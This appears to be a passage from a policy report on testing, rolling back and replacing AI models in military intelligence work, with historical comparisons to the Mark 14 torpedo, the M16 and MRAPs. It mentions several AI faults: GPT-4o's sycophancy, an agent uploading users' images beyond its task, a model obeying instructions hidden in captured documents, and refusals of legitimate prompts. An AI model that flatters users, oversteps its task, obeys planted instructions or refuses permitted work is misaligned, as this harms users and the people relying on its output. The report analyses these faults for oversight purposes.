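| Signs of a data leak or a hidden instruction in a report | Suspend both versions and work by hand | At once, before any investigation |
| Neither version has produced anything by 04:30 | Analysts write the eight most urgent summaries | 05:30 that morning |

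The first two triggers use ratings because software can check them in every summary. A model at the contract's limit of one error in 200 would make two errors in one night about once every two months. That false alarm is harmless because staff only have to open the other set. Three errors in one night would happen by chance about once every two and a half years. The monthly trigger catches slower declines. A model with twice the permitted error rate would set it off in slightly more than half of months, and a model at the limit would do so in about one month out of 50.

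OpenAI uses a similar 30-minute limit for its own training runs and evaluations. As Forlini (2026) reported in August, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This default is useful because staff on duty at night don't have to prove a fault before they pause. But in September, according to Business Standard, the automatic stop failed, staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The headquarters should therefore let the head of the night shift order any response in the table without anyone else's approval, and should practise the order every few months.

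For the last trigger, four analysts can write eight summaries in an hour, at half an hour per summary. The commander would also get a list of the remaining reports with their ratings. To stay in practice, the analysts could write ten of the 40 summaries themselves one night a month, which would take about five hours of work in total.

The plan also has to deal with summaries that people have already read. Suppose the staff find a fault nine nights after it began. The log lists 360 summaries from the faulty version, and checking all of them at ten minutes each would take 60 hours, or two and a half working days for three analysts. The analysts should start with the summaries used in decisions that nobody has carried out yet. If there are 30 of those, they can finish them in under two hours.

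Whoever finds an error should telephone the person who relied on the summary, because a corrected file may go unread for days. If that person has already acted on the error, staff should send the correct information to whoever can still limit the damage and record the case as an incident. Staff should also mark the remaining summaries as suspect until someone checks them.

### What a rollback cannot undo

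Returning to an earlier version changes only what the model does from then on. OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and uploaded it to an image-hosting site, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months*. The company was trying to have the images removed, but it has no sure way of knowing who copied them before removal. Similarly, if a model sends classified text to the wrong network, restoring last month's weights doesn't retrieve the text, and staff have to treat the information as compromised.

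Some decisions based on a faulty summary, such as a military strike, cannot be reversed. Others usually can, though reversing them takes time and resources, as when a commander has to move a supply convoy back.

Errors can also spread through other documents. If an analyst copies an invented statement from Monday's summary into an assessment on Wednesday, another headquarters may quote that assessment in a report on Friday. That report then arrives as one of the night's 300, and the restored version summarises it as if it were new evidence. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. Analysts can trace the statement much more easily if every summary has an identification number that people copy along with the text.

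### When the older version is more dangerous

Rolling back can also reopen a security hole. During its September tests, OpenAI found that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. A headquarters that had installed the fixed code and then restored an older copy of its whole system would have brought the flaw back, with no security notice to alert its staff.

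Staff should restore only the part that failed. If the new weights produce bad summaries, staff can go back to the old weights and keep the current security software.

This doesn't help if the old weights are the weak point. Suppose the new version invents a statement in one of every 100 summaries, while the old version is more likely to obey an instruction an enemy has hidden in a captured document. Neither version is safe for all 40 summaries. If only five of them draw on captured documents, analysts could write those five in two and a half hours of work, and the old version could write the rest.

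The old version may also do the job less well than it once did, because its inputs have changed. If an ally adopted a new report format last month, for example, the old version may never have processed a report in that format. Before the staff go back to the old version, they should test it on reports from a few recent nights. If both versions run side by side, they will already have done this.

### Whether easy rollback justifies lighter testing

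A buyer with a good rollback might reasonably want to test less. Tests never find everything, and OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that real use helps reveal problems its evaluations miss. The earlier model of delay supported less testing on the assumption that a rollback removes 80% of the harm, but the real share depends on how soon somebody notices the fault.

Take invented statements, which software is bad at spotting. Let *f* be the share of summaries that contain one. With the same random checks as before (four summaries a day, 80% of errors caught), the average wait for the first detection is *W* = 1 / (3.2 × *f*) days. Without a rollback, the fault would last until the next release, about 49 days later. If the staff roll back as soon as they find the first error, the share of the harm that still occurs is

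(*W* / 49) × (1 − e^(−49/*W*)).

The second factor allows for the chance that nobody finds the fault before the next release. The table compares rollback with testing and assumes a test catches any fault that appears in its sample.

| Summaries with an invented statement | Chance that a test of 100 catches it | Chance that a test of 1,000 catches it | Harm that rollback removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
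| 1 in 5 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 97% |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 86% | 14% |

Rollback works best against frequent faults. The short test of 100 summaries also finds these faults and takes three analysts about six hours, so easy rollback is a poor reason to skip it. When a fault affects one summary in 500, rollback removes only a seventh of the harm, because the fault usually goes unnoticed until the next release. The long test protects better against such faults.

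The table also rests on two assumptions that favor rollback: that the staff switch after one bad summary, and that every error does the same harm whenever it occurs. If the first error leads to a strike, the staff will have detected the fault too late to prevent it.

The GPT-4o case supports both sides. The rollback limited the harm, since users had the faulty version for about five days instead of several weeks. But better testing might have prevented the episode with little extra effort. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because offline results were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days meant a very large number of conversations.

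For a tool that drafts routine letters, the claim is mostly right. One poor letter in 500 does little damage, the sender can correct it, and ten days of checking would be more trouble than the fault. For the commander's briefing, an easy rollback justifies only an earlier start for the six planners, who can open the original reports. They could start using the new version after the 100-summary test, while the long test and shadow use continue. They would get it more than three weeks earlier, and the commander would keep the old version until the tests were complete.

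## Replacing a supplier: the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic

A rollback doesn't help a government that wants to stop using a supplier, because the earlier versions come from the same company. In 2026, the Defense Department spent about seven months removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems. The reason was a contract dispute, not a technical failure.

### How the department came to depend on Claude

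US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

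The main platform was Palantir's Maven. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, describes how officials organised satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets. They also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors, similar to what the intelligence staff want from their summariser.

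Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

Anthropic told the court that, apart from the talks over these limits, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The government mentioned one fault in its briefs. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

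### The two uses in dispute

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", the kind of term Hegseth later ordered for all AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

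The department held that the government should decide how to use a model within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's other vendors had never raised them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department, pointing to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical model reserves control over lawful military uses.

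Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that the weapons makers that supply the department therefore can't rely on Claude. Neither use is among the two that Anthropic refused to allow in the negotiations, so Michael may have been describing its more general terms.

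Testing could inform only part of this dispute. The department could measure how often Claude picks the wrong target, but someone would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable. No test can settle whether existing law protects Americans well enough from AI surveillance.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and a six-month phase-out of Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to start replacing Claude while using it in a war.

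### Whether the migration finished

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation | 0 |
| 1 May | The department announces agreements with other suppliers | 63 |
| 8 June | The press reports that it is still testing replacements | 101 |
| 27 August | The six-month deadline passes | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael estimates that 90% of the work has moved | 195 |
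| 5 October | The department states that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

In May, Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said that integrating a model into classified systems takes a lot of work, so he could not easily turn on a few others, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*. The eight May agreements gave him formal alternatives, but signing them did not move any work to other vendors. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems in June.

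In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The department missed Hegseth's deadline by at most 39 days, a short delay for such a large change in wartime.

Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven had new models by the summer but some users kept using Claude. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and they included former officials and contractors who may not have known the latest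 position.

On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities" and ruled out supply chain work too. His denial was narrower than the October statement. The department has probably removed Claude from its main military systems, but outsiders can't confirm that it has done so everywhere.

### What officials claim and what anyone has measured

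Michael's 90% is an estimate, and he did not specify whether it was a share of systems, users, tasks or requests. If the department had moved 90 of 100 systems but left the ten busiest on Claude, it could truthfully report 90% even if most of the work still ran on Claude.

He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He may be right, but he published no survey, error rates or timings. Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, so he has a reason to want the migration to look good. Users may have preferred ChatGPT partly because they were comparing a new version with an older Claude.

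The anecdotes on the other side are no better as evidence. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official attributed the difference to missing connections on GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or use a model inside their inbox, and changing the model would not fix that.

A proper comparison would give Claude and its replacement the same old reports and count the errors each makes. The department had months to do this and may have done so in secret. Buyers in the same position should run the comparison before they switch off the old model, because they may not get access to it again.

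### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her saying that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair procedure.

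Her judgment struck down one designation, along with the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's directive and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even outside government work. It left the department free to choose another supplier. According to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the government had 60 days to appeal, which made the deadline 26 October. It is unclear whether the government appealed.

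The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on the company's actions rather than its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

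The fear the majority described is about what a future Claude might do. The government had conceded in California that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic could therefore change the model's behaviour only through a new version, which the department could test first. But the concern remains, because a test might well miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations.

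On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

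The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Three rulings are a small sample for that prediction.

For now, the department can exclude Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Even if Anthropic wins, the department doesn't have to buy Claude again. The outcome matters more to contractors, some of whom built Claude into their products or used it to write them. The National Law Review reports that contracting offices have asked contractors to certify their position on the designation, but the wording of the requests varies, so a company may have to answer separately for each contract.

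### What replacing a model involves

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". The intelligence staff's summariser is much simpler than Maven, but replacing it would still take five kinds of work.

Engineers would first have to connect the new model to the store of reports, the log and the software that checks for missing ratings. An official would then have to authorize the new arrangement, and Courtney estimates that authorization takes three to six months or longer. If the new supplier also needs a clearance, the wait could be far longer, since Anthropic's took 18 months. In practice, only a supplier that already has its clearances can replace another within six months.

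The staff would also have to rewrite the prompts for the new model. Five rounds of changes, each checked on 100 summaries from outside the offline test, would take about 83 hours. If the model files reports or searches databases, the staff would also have to adapt and test its tools.

Testing comes next and usually takes about 55 days from the day the new model reaches the secret network. During their month of trial use, the planners also have to learn how the new model tends to behave. Staff should plant faults again, because the old detection rate no longer applies.

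A six-month deadline, like the one Hegseth set, leaves 126 days for everything before those tests. An authorization that took three months would fit, but one that took six would not, unless the staff did some of the testing on unclassified reports while they waited.

For a large platform, testing could easily become the longest part of replacing a model. If a system like Maven used a model for 30 tasks, and each needed 170 hours of offline checking, three analysts would need about 43 weeks, longer than the department's entire migration. The department must have used more people, tested less, or relied heavily on Palantir and the new suppliers.

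Switching suppliers is much easier if the old supplier keeps working until the new one is ready. The department required Anthropic to provide Claude for up to six months after the designation, even as it banned other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A contract should state this duty explicitly and set a realistic period. Nine months would have covered the Pentagon's migration with some time to spare. The duty should apply whichever side ends the contract, except where continued use would be unsafe.

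### Buying from several suppliers

Michael says relying on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. The department now aims to have several models. Rand Waldron of Oracle said that officials "want to replace Anthropic with four model providers", and he expects different models to suit different tasks, such as writing code, managing supplies and targeting. Oracle would benefit from such a change because it sells cloud computing that can host many companies' models, but Waldron is probably right that no model will be best at everything.

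A second supplier also strengthens the buyer in negotiations. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but Michael's later account suggests that none could quickly take over on the classified networks. A tested alternative would have made the threat to switch suppliers more credible and the switch less disruptive. The US Air Force bought competing fighter engines for similar reasons.

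The main drawback is that there are more versions to test. If three suppliers each release a version every 49 days, a new one arrives about every 16 days. The offline test and shadow use take about 370 hours per version, so testing all three would take about 1,110 hours every seven weeks, while three full-time analysts can work only 840 hours in that period.

The staff could instead keep one main model and one backup. Testing every second release of the main model takes about 1,400 hours a year. After a first round of shadow use, the backup might need only two offline tests a year, which would add 340 hours, or about a quarter, to that total.

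The value of a backup depends on the risk of losing the main supplier without notice. Without a backup, staff would need at least 145 days to authorize and test a replacement. During that time analysts would write the summaries by hand, which at 20 hours a night comes to 2,900 hours. The backup saves work on average if the chance of such a loss is above about 12% a year (340 / 2,900). Including licences and hardware would raise that threshold, while including the harm from late briefings would lower it.

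When a portal offers several models, an analyst who dislikes one model's warning that two reports conflict can keep asking other models until one leaves the warning out. The staff should decide in advance which model's answer counts.

### When suppliers fail together

If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. A summariser that runs once a night would lose about one night in 27 years.

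But the failures are often not independent. Two models may run on the same cloud, and every model on GenAI.mil depends on the portal itself. Let *s* be the share of time when a shared cause takes down both, and *p* the chance that a supplier is down for its own reasons the rest of the time. The chance that both are down is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*².

The table keeps each supplier's total downtime at 1%, and varies how much of it has a shared cause.

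| Share of each supplier's downtime with a shared cause | Both down | Nights lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01% of the time | One in 27 years |
| A tenth | 0.11% | One in two and a half years |
| Half | 0.50% | One in 200 nights |
| All | 1% | One in 100 nights |

Even if only a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, both suppliers are down at the same time about 11 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. A buyer should ask where each model runs before paying for a second model. A backup on a different cloud may be worth more than a slightly better model on the same cloud.

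Two models can also give the same wrong answer. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so both may misread an unusual phrase. Both may also miss a reliability rating that an ally puts in a scanned footnote. If staff use one model to check the other, the check will not catch these shared errors.

The staff can measure this by running both models on the same 1,000 reports. Suppose each model gets ten summaries wrong. If the errors were independent, the expected number of reports that both models get wrong would be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be about 0.5%. If the staff find four, the models share a weakness, and their agreement on a report of that kind is poor evidence that the summary is right.

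The analysts are a useful backup because they don't depend on a cloud host or a model's training data. They still need the secret network to read reports, so the headquarters should also decide how to get the most urgent reports to them when that network is down.

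## Weapons fielded before they were proven: the Mark 14 torpedo and the M16 rifle

The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which often failed, and the US Army sent its infantry into Vietnam with the M16 rifle, which jammed. Both weapons were reasonable ideas. The Navy kept the Mark 14 until 1980, and the M16 is still in service. But both had faults that fairly cheap tests could have found, and officials at first blamed the men who used them.

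### Three faults in one torpedo

The Mark 14 carried about 500 pounds of explosive and had two ways of setting it off. The magnetic exploder sensed how a steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field and was supposed to fire under the keel, where an explosion does the most damage. The contact exploder was supposed to fire if the torpedo struck the ship's side.

A torpedo cost about $10,000, so the Navy rarely blew one up. In 1926 it fired two live torpedoes with an early magnetic exploder at an old submarine. One sank the target and the other passed underneath without exploding. The Navy did not repeat the test before the war. It once offered the Bureau of Ordnance, which developed its torpedoes, an old destroyer as a target. The bureau declined the offer, under which it could not use live warheads and would have had to pay to refloat the ship if a torpedo hit it by mistake.

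In December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes without a hit, and its captain suspected that they were running too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance tended to blame the crews. By June 1942 American submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes. That month Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, had one of them fire at a fishing net. The first torpedo, set to run at 10 feet, tore a hole in the net at 25 feet. The bureau objected that the crew had not balanced the torpedoes properly, so Lockwood repeated the test in July and got much the same result.

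On 1 August the bureau accepted that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep. Its designers had tested it with a practice warhead that was lighter than the real one. They had also put the depth sensor where the water flowing past gave a false reading, and the instrument they used to check the depth had the same flaw.

When crews corrected the depth, more torpedoes passed close enough to a hull to set off the magnetic exploder, and many exploded too early. The Pacific Fleet switched the device off in the summer of 1943. Ralph Christie, who had helped develop it and now commanded submarines in Australia, kept his boats using it for months longer.

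The crews then depended on the contact exploder. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa crippled a 19,000-ton Japanese whale factory ship, then fired nine torpedoes at its side from about 875 yards away, at close to a right angle. None exploded. If even half of the Navy's torpedoes had worked on such a shot, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been only one in 512. The ship was stationary, so poor aim could not explain the result.

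Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had his staff drop dummy warheads from a crane onto steel. Seven out of ten exploders failed when they struck squarely, and about half as many failed when they struck at an angle. A square hit stopped the torpedo so abruptly that friction slowed the firing pin before it could reach the detonator. The mechanism had worked in the older, slower torpedoes the bureau took it from, and lighter pins made it work in the Mark 14.

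| Fault | Effect | What ended it | Months after Pearl Harbor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running depth | Torpedoes passed under the target | Bureau accepted the fault, August 1942 | 8 |
| Magnetic exploder | Fired too early or not at all | Pacific Fleet switched it off, summer 1943 | About 19 |
| Contact exploder | Failed on a square hit | Lighter firing pins, September 1943 | 21 |

The faults took so long to find partly because they hid one another. If a torpedo passed under a ship, no one could tell whether its contact exploder worked.

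The same thing could happen to the intelligence staff's summariser. Suppose a filter blanks 40 of 50 summaries about nerve agents, and the model omits the reliability rating from two of the other ten. After the supplier corrects the filter, ten of the 50 summaries lack a rating. The model's error rate was 20% all along, but the correction appears to have made omissions five times as common. The staff should therefore rerun the whole offline test after a repair, because it reveals cases that nobody could examine before.

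### How the M16 reached Vietnam

The best official account of the rifle is the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), which draws on more than 3,500 documents. The Army was investigating itself, but the panel's findings were often unflattering.

The M16 began as the AR15, a light rifle that fired small, fast bullets. In 1963 the Army expected to buy only about 85,000, mostly for airborne and special forces. It regarded the rifle as a special-purpose item, so it did little formal testing in 1963 or 1964. Then American troops took on combat missions in Vietnam and asked for large numbers of the rifle. In December 1965 the Army approved the M16 for its infantry battalions there, with few improvements on the 1960 and 1963 prototypes.

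The M16 went through about 250 tests over the years, but only two took place in the tropics, where the rifle had seen all its combat.

The most damaging omission came in the spring of 1964, before the rush, when the Army tested new powders for the rifle's ammunition without measuring the cyclic rate, which is how fast the rifle fires when a soldier holds down the trigger. The ammunition used a DuPont powder with extruded grains, but DuPont said it couldn't mass-produce the powder within the limits on velocity and pressure. The Army was struggling to get bids for its ammunition, so it tested other powders between 17 March and 10 April. By June it had approved a "ball" powder, with roughly round grains, from Olin Mathieson.

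Ball powder drove the rifle's mechanism harder, which made it fire faster. The specification allowed up to 850 rounds a minute, but some rifles approached 960 in the Army's trials of 1965 and 1966. The firearms writer Christopher Bartocci puts the increase at more than 200 rounds a minute. At the higher speed, the bolt, which closes the chamber, could bounce as it shut, and then the rifle might not fire.

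Colt's, the manufacturer, kept testing its rifles with the older powder until late 1966. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* reported that most of the ammunition supplied since 1964 contained the newer ball powder, so the rifles were passing factory tests with ammunition that many soldiers did not have. The intelligence staff would make the same mistake if it tested new weights with one system prompt and used them with another.

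The war is not enough to explain this. When the Army chose the powder, it still thought it was making a single limited purchase. The test took more than three weeks, and measuring the rate of fire would have made it only slightly longer.

### The repairs

Colt's proposed a heavier buffer, the part that cushions the bolt's recoil, in January 1966. Springfield Armory finished its tests in May, and the new part entered production in December. The Army did not finish its most thorough comparison of the old and new buffers until January 1968.

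The chamber, which holds the cartridge, was another weak point. Its unplated steel corroded in the heat and humidity, and spent cases could then stick in it. In April 1967 Colt's proposed plating the chamber with chrome, and the Army agreed within about six weeks without testing the change. The Air Force had tried six plated rifles. The Army had also sent 12 to Vietnam, but a technical team that looked for them in May found only two and no useful data. Chrome-plated chambers began arriving in September. They reduced failures to extract spent cases, but some other malfunctions became more common.

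A House Armed Services subcommittee led by Richard Ichord of Missouri published its findings on 19 October 1967. Its *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* called ball powder the major contributor to the rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and concluded that test data had not justified switching to it.

In the U.S. Army panel's figures, the overall malfunction rate rose after the Army approved ball powder, but failures to extract, the most dangerous kind, fell sharply, presumably because the mechanism had more energy to pull out the case. The panel warned that these were not "hard" data, since the tests differed widely, and hardly any took place in tropical conditions. The subcommittee was clearly right that the Army approved the powder without knowing what it would do to the rifle. Its claim that the powder was the main cause of malfunctions in Vietnam is less certain,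 because corroded chambers could have caused most of the stuck cases.

By 1968 the Army could not easily have gone back to the old type of powder. From late 1966, two ammunition plants loaded a new extruded powder from DuPont. But the heavier buffer suited ball powder, and the extruded powder contributed to malfunctions in a trial in Panama in January 1968. The Defense Department temporarily stopped using it in ordinary cartridges. The DuPont powder was a new formula, so this was not a true rollback, but the episode supports keeping a model's old prompt and filters along with its weights.

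### Blaming the user

The Army's first investigating team was in Vietnam from October to December 1966 and concluded that the malfunctions came mainly from poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. Later surveys gradually shifted attention to the rifle itself.

| Survey | Main findings |
| --- | --- |
| Army Weapons Command, April–May 1967 | Maintenance had improved, but about 10% of rifles would need a new barrel every three months |
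| Ichord subcommittee, June 1967 | At least half of the men interviewed had had serious malfunctions, and about half preferred the older M14 |
| Defense Secretary's office, August–September 1967 | Dirty cartridges and badly maintained chambers caused most stoppages; performance was satisfactory and improving |
| Army review panel, January–February 1968 | Cases still stuck often enough to reduce confidence; improving the rifle mattered as much as caring for it |

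The soldiers did make mistakes. Even in 1968, about 23% of the men questioned were oiling their ammunition, against instructions. But the Army had prepared them poorly. About 24% had received no M16 training before they arrived in Vietnam, and one brigade got its rifles ten days before it left. Cleaning equipment and manuals were in short supply. According to HistoryNet, the first aluminium cleaning rods also broke easily, and soldiers needed them to push out stuck cartridge cases.

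Cleaning could not repair a chamber that had already corroded. Marine Corps representatives told the panel that an inspection had found about 65% of the Corps's M16s unserviceable because of pitted chambers. The Marines replaced them at once.

Congress seems to have learned of the problem largely through the soldiers' families. An essay republished by the history site Bunk describes how soldiers wrote to their parents about their rifles and the parents forwarded the letters to their congressmen. The Army's official channels sent complaints to the people who had chosen the powder or were responsible for the training. The Post Office's handling of complaints about Horizon had a similar weakness.

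An institution can tell user error from a design fault by checking whether the failure persists when the user does everything right. The Tinosa's crew did this almost by accident. If poor aim had been the problem, the most careful shots should have worked best, but square hits were the most likely to fail. The headquarters could test a complaint about the summariser in the same way, by having its most careful analyst rerun the reports with the approved prompt. If the summaries still leave out the rating, telling planners to open the original reports may limit the harm, but the model still needs repair.

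### Why the Army did not return to the M14

The M14 was more reliable, and many soldiers wanted it back. In the reliability part of the 1965–66 trials, the Army counted stoppages per 1,000 rounds. If stoppages occur at random, those rates give the chance of at least one in a 20-round magazine:

| Weapon | Stoppages per 1,000 rounds | Chance of a stoppage in 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M14 | 4.76 | 9% |
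| M16 | 20.56 | 34% |
| Colt automatic rifle | 1.38 | 3% |

The Colt automatic rifle was basically an M16 with a new type of buffer. Its result suggests that much of the M16's trouble could be fixed, and that the fixed rifle might do better than the M14. But the samples were small, and some rifles jammed far more than others, so the table is a rough guide at best.

The M16 also had advantages that the Army could not add to the M14. In a field experiment reported in 1959, a squad of five to seven men with AR15s was as effective as ten men with M14s. The M14 was too heavy, and it was so hard to control on automatic that most soldiers had a version that fired only one shot at a time. In a 1966 study based mainly on computer simulation, small-calibre rifles were better for wars like Vietnam, but the M14's larger round was better for a war in Europe.

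The Army's chief of staff chose the M16 as the standard rifle on 7 November 1966. The first survey team was still in Vietnam, so he did not have its full findings. Returning to the M14 would have required new production while units in Vietnam needed rifles quickly.

He was probably right, given how long the rifle has stayed in use, but the men who carried it in 1966 and 1967 suffered because of the missing tests. The choice between revising a model and rolling it back similarly depends on whether anyone has found a repair that works and whether the old version can still do the job. But unlike a soldier in the field, who can't carry two rifles, a headquarters can use the old version while the supplier works on the new one.

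The purchase also left the Army dependent on Colt's. In October 1964 the company offered to license production rights for a 5.5% royalty if the total reached at least 540,000 rifles. The Army refused because it saw no need for so many. Within two years it needed far more, but it did not sign a contract for the rights until 30 June 1967. A ministry that buys a model for a small pilot could ask for an option on wider use before it depends on the supplier. The option would set the price and the ministry's rights to old versions.

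### When haste paid

The Defense Department was right to hurry when it bought mine-resistant ambush protected vehicles, or MRAPs, for Iraq and Afghanistan. These trucks have a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a bomb under the road. Marines in Iraq asked for more than 1,000 in 2005 but didn't get them. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the department's top purchasing priority. The department eventually bought more than 20,000 for over $40 billion.

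The department bought from several manufacturers at the same time and tested the vehicles while factories were building more of them. Some were top-heavy and rolled over, and many were too big for Afghan roads, so the department ordered a lighter type in 2009.

The number of lives MRAPs saved is disputed. One Pentagon estimate was as high as 40,000, which is hard to believe. That would be 8,000 a year over five years, but only about 900 American troops died in Iraq from all causes in 2007. In 2012, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualties in different units and found MRAPs no better at preventing deaths than vehicles with medium armour, which cost about a third as much. Defenders of the program answered that a bomb was much less likely to kill people in an MRAP than in a Humvee, the lighter vehicle it often replaced.

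Both findings can be true, because one compares MRAPs with medium armour and the other with Humvees. Comparing units is also difficult if commanders send the best-protected vehicles down the most dangerous roads. Buying MRAPs was probably worthwhile, though perhaps not in such numbers.

In the earlier model of delay, each day without MRAPs did great harm, because bombs could easily destroy the vehicles troops were using. Armies in southern Africa had also used hulls of the same basic design since the 1970s, so the department knew that the hull worked, although it was taking risks with weight, handling and price.

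The MRAP case is therefore better evidence for buying a proven system quickly than for adopting the newest one quickly. That lesson is closer to Kane and Chaudhry's position than to the 30-day rule.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The M16's ammunition is a better comparison for a hosted AI model than the rifle is. A rifle changes after delivery only through wear or what its owner does to it, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can replace it overnight. Each delivery of ammunition could change how a rifle behaved even if nobody had touched the rifle, much as a new filter can change how a summariser behaves. However, a soldier could keep some of the old cartridges, while the buyer of a hosted service has no copy of the old model to keep.

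Software is also much easier to correct everywhere at once. In early 1968, more than a year after the new buffer entered production, 16% of the men the Army questioned said their rifles still didn't have it. OpenAI, by contrast, restored the old GPT-4o for all its users in about a day.

It would have helped less with the torpedo. The Navy fielded better firing pins within about two months of the Tinosa's attack, but finding the faults and persuading the bureau that they were real took most of the 21 months. A supplier that can correct a model in an hour may still take months to accept that something is wrong. A faulty update to a hosted service can also reach every user at once, whereas the Army's rifles did not all fail together.

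In some of its trials, the Army tested only two M16s, and one was unusually bad. Unlike rifles, copies of the same model version are identical, so the staff can test one copy and apply the result to the others. They have to sample different reports instead of different machines.

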